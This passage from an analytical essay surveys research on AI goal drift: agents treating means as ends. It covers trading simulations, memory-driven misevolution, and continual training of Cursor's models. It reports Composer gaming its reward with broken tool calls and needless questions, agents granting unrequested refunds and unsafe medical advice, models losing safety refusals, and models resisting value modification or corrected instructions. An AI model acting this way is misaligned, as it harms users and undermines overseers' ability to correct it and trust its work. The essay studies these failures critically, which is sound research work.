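Their main example has three states. The first gives a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. The agent then reaches the middle state, which gives a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move on to the third state, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the first. The middle state is a means because its own reward is negative, but it is the only way to reach M.

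Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the first state and then one step in each of the other two. It earns −1 + 20 = 19 every 102 steps on average, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible result.

Suppose the designers use a faulty reward function that gives 1 in the middle state instead of −1 and is correct everywhere else. The full cycle yields 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, but an agent that stays in the middle gets 1 at every step. Staying is the best policy under the faulty function, although its true average reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

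| What the agent does | True average reward | Average under the faulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves on | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stays in the first state | 0 | 0 |
| Stays in the middle state | −1 | 1 |

The reward for being in the middle can be lower than 1. A condition derived in the paper's longer version, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), implies that anything above 20/101, or about 0.2, makes staying there optimal in this example. Marklund and colleagues also prove that if the reward function mixes true reward with any share of value, however small, staying in the middle becomes optimal when M is large enough and ε small enough. With M at 20 and ε at 0.01, a mixture of 93% reward and 7% value is enough.

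A system that learns its reward function from people's choices can mix instrumental goals with intrinsic ones. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. A common method is to show people short clips of behaviour and assume that they prefer the clip with more reward. If they also consider where each clip is likely to lead, the system will mistake value, which includes expected future reward, for reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a reward function learned from unlimited comparisons of single steps differs from value only by a constant.

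Marklund and colleagues expect trouble when the agent can rarely revisit the highly rewarding states and can easily keep returning to some state that is useful but unrewarding. The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* fits this description. The player has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level, which ends the game. In an earlier experiment with a learned reward function, the agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment begins with patients resisting a compulsion for a minute or so and builds up to longer periods. A therapist whose reward function rewarded each short success might repeat the first exercise forever, because a cured patient would bring no more reward.

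In all these cases, the error is in the reward function rather than the agent, because the function rewards the means as if it were an end. An agent that stays in the middle state is getting the most reward it can, and the theorem does not require its goals to change. If the designers corrected the reward function and training continued, the agent might well start moving on again. Turner's argument also applies here, since a proof about the best policy for a reward function doesn't establish what a trained agent will value. But a reward for reaching the middle state would strengthen whatever led the agent there, so a real agent could come to value that state for its own sake.

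With a learned reward function, unlike an ordinary one, the reward signal itself rewards the means, as in the story about money. But the person's signal changes through their own experience of money and what it buys, whereas the AI's reward function picks up the error from other people's choices, possibly before the agent has acted.

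## Whether agents drift this way after training

Unlike the agents that collected useless keys and shields, an agent built on a language model may keep adapting while it works, in three ways. Text builds up in its context, the record of instructions, messages and past actions that the model rereads before each step. The agent may also save memories, notes or past episodes that it can look up in later tasks. Its developers may also keep training it, which changes its weights, the numbers inside the model that determine how it responds. A change in context lasts only until the run ends, and memories last until someone deletes them. A change in the weights can affect everything the model does afterwards.

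### A temporary goal in a trading simulation

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on the effect of context, designed to look for "early indicators of intrinsification". A language model manages a portfolio for an invented investment firm. Its system goal, the goal set in its standing instructions, is to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Under these instructions, it must first pursue profit alone until the firm manages $5 billion, because a firm of that size could take part in large environmental investments. It must then ignore profit, put its whole budget into low-emission stocks and sell its high-emission ones. Nobody tells the agent when the firm reaches $5 billion, so it has to keep checking.

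The researchers set the profit phase in advance to last between 2 and 64 quarters of simulated trading, and then gave the agent 10 quarters to return to cutting emissions. The fast-growing stocks had high emissions, so no purchase could serve both goals. At the end of the profit phase, more than 95% of each agent's portfolio was in these stocks.

Arike and colleagues measured drift by comparing each run with a baseline in which the same model pursued its system goal from the start. One score measures drift through actions. If the baseline agent put 80% of its available budget into low-emission stocks and the agent coming out of the profit phase put in only 60%, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A second score measures drift through inaction, which is the agent's failure to sell the high-emission stocks it already held. An agent that finished with 30% of its portfolio in those stocks, against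 5% in the baseline, would score 0.25. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, but by very different amounts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift through actions in all 240 of its runs, although half of them included pressure for profit from emails and news articles. It left some old stocks unsold, but only in the hardest conditions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 quarters, even without that pressure. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost none of the wrong stocks without the pressure, but it left more of its old ones unsold as the profit phase grew longer. GPT-4o drifted more than Haiku on both scores after 32 and 64 quarters.

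Across models and conditions, agents drifted more through inaction than through actions, even though their instructions explicitly told them to sell. At the end, the researchers also asked each agent what goal it was following. Without outside pressure, the agents that had drifted nearly always described a mixture of profit and low emissions, and only GPT-4o mini ever named profit alone.

### Imitation of the earlier record

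Arike and colleagues then tested whether the agent drifted because it lost track of its instructions as more text followed them. They replaced the whole profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token (a word or piece of a word). Most of the drift disappeared, so length alone could not explain it.

Another possible cause of the drift was that the agent copied its own earlier behaviour. To test this, the researchers replaced everything the agent had written in the profit phase with random strings. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies, and it tended to rise most in the models that had drifted most in the earlier experiment. Arike and colleagues regard imitation as the main cause but call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations between the two experiments were not statistically significant. Each correlation was also calculated from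 only five phase lengths. The test is indirect too, because an agent that copies nonsense cannot buy or sell anything, so it gets the maximum drift score without pursuing profit.

Better support comes from a check the researchers ran to see whether large portfolios were simply harder to manage. They deleted the record of the profit phase and left the agent with its instructions and its stocks. Longer profit phases then no longer led to significantly more drift, so the drift towards profit seems to have come from the text of the record. If the agent had come to value profit for its own sake, longer profit phases would presumably still have led to more drift after the record was deleted.

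### Newer models and inherited drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with five newer models, testing two of them with and without extended reasoning. In one test, the system goal was profit, and for 30 quarters the agents received messages pressing them to protect the environment. GPT-4o mini drifted again, but the newer models showed almost no drift.

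The models did much worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted too. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

For the goal-switching test, Menon and colleagues mostly kept the original design but reversed the goals, making profit the system goal and cutting emissions the temporary means. When the newer models worked from their own records, they consistently recognised when to switch. Most then drifted little, although Qwen3-235B and both versions of Sonnet 4.5 did worse after a 32-quarter first phase. When the models instead continued GPT-4o mini's record, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini consistently returned to zero drift after a 16-quarter first phase,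 but only GPT-5.1 did so after 32 quarters.

The other models typically put new money into fast-growing stocks, as they should, but kept the low-emission stocks they already had. In one run, Qwen3-235B correctly stated that profit was now its only objective and called two poor performers "prime candidates for sale". It then kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders", although its instructions were to use all its funds for profit.

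Inherited drift also depended on the task. In a second simulation by Menon and colleagues, the agent sorts the queue of patients in a hospital emergency room. Most models recovered fully in this simulation after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The researchers suspect this is because sorting a queue leaves less doubt about what to do.

### Inertia or a new goal

Some of the trading agents showed the first mark of an intrinsic goal, since they kept stocks that their instructions had made useless. They did not show the second, which is finding new ways to achieve the goal. Keeping a stock takes no effort, and buying more of the same kind repeats a routine. Neither research group describes an agent that, for example, delayed checking the firm's size to prolong the first phase.

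Inertia also explains the direction of the drift. The agents in the original experiment held on to profitable stocks, and those in the follow-up held on to low-emission ones. A growing attachment to money would explain only the original result. It is also hard to say that the agents that named the right goal but still failed to sell had adopted a new goal.

The experiment also differs in two ways from what the 2023 proposal describes. The model's weights never changed, so no reward could strengthen anything in it. The agents were also instructed to pursue profit rather than discovering for themselves that it was useful, so an agent that failed to switch may only have followed a two-part instruction badly.

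Arike and colleagues acknowledge that they studied goals given in instructions, not goals acquired in training, and that they used a single simulation where two goals were always opposed. Because Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so well, they consider the test too easy for strong models and advise against using it to compare future ones. Menon and colleagues add that agents in real use will face trade-offs less clear than a choice between two goals.

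Nobody appears to have published a goal-switching test on the leading models of late 2026, but other experiments from that year help separate the possible causes of drift. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) told coding agents to favour speed over security and put arguments for security in the code comments. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth of twelve tasks it broke the rule in every run. When it was told to favour security and the comments contained arguments for speed, it hardly drifted. The model drifted towards a value it probably already had from its training, so the drift can be explained without an instrumental goal becoming intrinsic.

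Unclear instructions can produce similar behaviour. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026), an agent sent updates to clients of a simulated investment firm while a manager kept asking for more recipients. When the instructions did not specify who was eligible, the agent contacted people it should not have in 13 of 15 runs. When they specified this, the number fell to 4 of 15 according to the detailed results, or 2 according to the abstract.

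In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), agents seldom took unwanted instrumental actions, and whether they did depended on how useful the actions were. We would expect this from agents that still value such actions only as means. However, the seven scenarios were short and gave the agents no long-running memory in which an attachment to those means could develop.

### Memories of what worked

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that save past cases and the feedback they received. A customer-service agent, for instance, may find in its memory that refunds went along with high ratings and start offering refunds to customers who never asked for one.

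The researchers wrote 40 test cases of this kind in sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did what had scored well in the past at the expense of the user or the business. Without the memories, no model ever did so. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered a person who had been shot only reassurance and advice to breathe deeply.

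The change can be sudden. In a 100-round customer service simulation, an agent behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety collapsed. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it.

These agents fit the 2023 argument better than the trading agents do. Nobody told them to value refunds, and they picked up the habit because refunds coincided with success. *ANCHOR* (2026), which uses the same kind of test, refers to "memory-driven goal drift". But the agent still has a reason to give refunds, since its memories link them to high ratings. Researchers could test whether it values refunds for their own sake by telling it that the company no longer collects ratings and seeing whether it stops giving them. Shao and colleagues did tell agents to treat their memories as references and decide independently. The average rate of bad choices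 fell from 71.8% to 51.4%, so part of the problem was probably too much trust in precedent.

In an experiment on mathematics problems, an AI agent kept using a means, reasoning without a tool, where it was no longer useful. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, trained a small language model to use a coding tool. The agent lost 0.7 units for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it, and gained 1.2 for a correct answer on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. It then went through rounds of easy problems, which it could usually solve without the tool, with the record of its results added to its prompt. After five rounds, its use of the tool on hard problems had fallen from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy on them from 59.2% to 45.2%.

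These figures imply that the agent's average earnings on a hard problem, after costs, fell from about 2.5 units to about 2.0. Avoiding the tool had saved money on easy problems, and the agent kept avoiding it on hard ones, where this lost money. But the agent was only repeating a method that had worked, and it could not have learned from the easy problems that the method would fail on hard ones. Han and colleagues describe the change as lasting, but they did not test whether a few failures on hard problems would reverse it.

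### Training that continues in use

Most deployed language models keep the same weights until their developer releases a new version, but some products now learn from their users almost continuously. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. The company, Cursor, uses reinforcement learning to improve the model based on which suggestions people accept or reject. Cursor also retrains its coding agent, Composer, on real user interactions and releases a new version every five hours, according to a summary on the developer site daily.dev. Such products largely meet the proposal's condition that agents keep adapting, although each version stays fixed while people use it.

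Cursor reports that reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers want, is "especially acute" in this kind of training. On hard tasks, Composer learned to issue broken commands to its tools. AI Beat (2026) explains that Cursor had originally removed malformed outputs from the training data, so Composer received no bad score when a task ended this way. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking users needless questions.

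Needless questions were a way for Composer to avoid bad scores, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it came to value asking questions for its own sake. Because the company retrains the model so often, it could investigate this by measuring how many versions it took for the questions to stop after the reward was corrected, and whether the model found new ways to delay.

Shao and colleagues studied a different kind of continued training, in which models learn from tasks they set themselves. Over 200 training steps, the models became steadily less safe. An agent that operates a computer lost its tendency to refuse harmful requests and to avoid phishing sites, which are built to steal personal details. This is goal drift in the broad sense, but the agents lost existing restraints rather than turning a means into an end. The loss of safety was also hard to reverse. Extra safety training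 raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before it trained on its own tasks.

None of these studies directly tests intrinsification in the weights. To do so, researchers could use the trading simulation and update the agent's weights throughout the first phase to reward profit. They would then clear its context, tell it that profit no longer served any purpose, and see whether it still pursued profit.

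### Whether a capable agent would prevent the change

One objection is that a capable agent would try to keep its intrinsic goals from changing, as Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. An agent that wanted to cut emissions, for example, would try not to become one that wanted profit. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) cites both for their related argument that such agents would try to preserve themselves. If Omohundro and Bostrom are right about goals, intrinsification should become less likely as agents get better at foreseeing the effects of their own learning.

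Arike and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ryan Greenblatt and others, which found that language models sometimes try to prevent developers from modifying the models' values, even without instructions to do so.

But an agent with a reason to prevent a change can do so only if it notices the change in time and has some control over its own learning. In one trading run, Claude 3.5 Haiku recalled both phases of its instructions in detail and then listed "abandoning environmental constraints entirely" as a stage in the fund's history. The run shows that an agent can have all the relevant information about a change without treating it as a problem, even if Haiku never held the emissions goal as its own and so had no reason to defend it.

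How much control an agent has over this drift depends on whether the change happens in its memories or its weights. An agent that writes its own memories could add a note that refunds are not the aim, or delete a misleading episode. It usually cannot edit its weights. It might influence its training indirectly, by behaving differently when it believes that developers are training it, but it would need to know a good deal about its situation to do so.

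Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also resist correction by people. They add that deceptive agents currently pose less risk because agents cannot pursue a goal steadily over long periods.

One of the researchers' own experiments is mildly reassuring. After a model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, they rewrote its standing instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5, which had both drifted in other tests, consistently kept seeking profit. The reasoning version of Sonnet 4.5 switched immediately, writing in one run, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" GPT-5.1, the model most resistant to drift, also switched immediately.

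These models, then, could hold steadily to a goal and still accept correction, perhaps because both depend on paying close attention to the standing instructions. However, GPT-5.1 accepted correction only through those instructions. In a separate test, it kept to its system goal in every run when a user's message told it to pursue the opposite one. An agent that had intrinsified a goal during training might keep it even when its standing instructions changed, but the experiment included no agent known to have such a goal.
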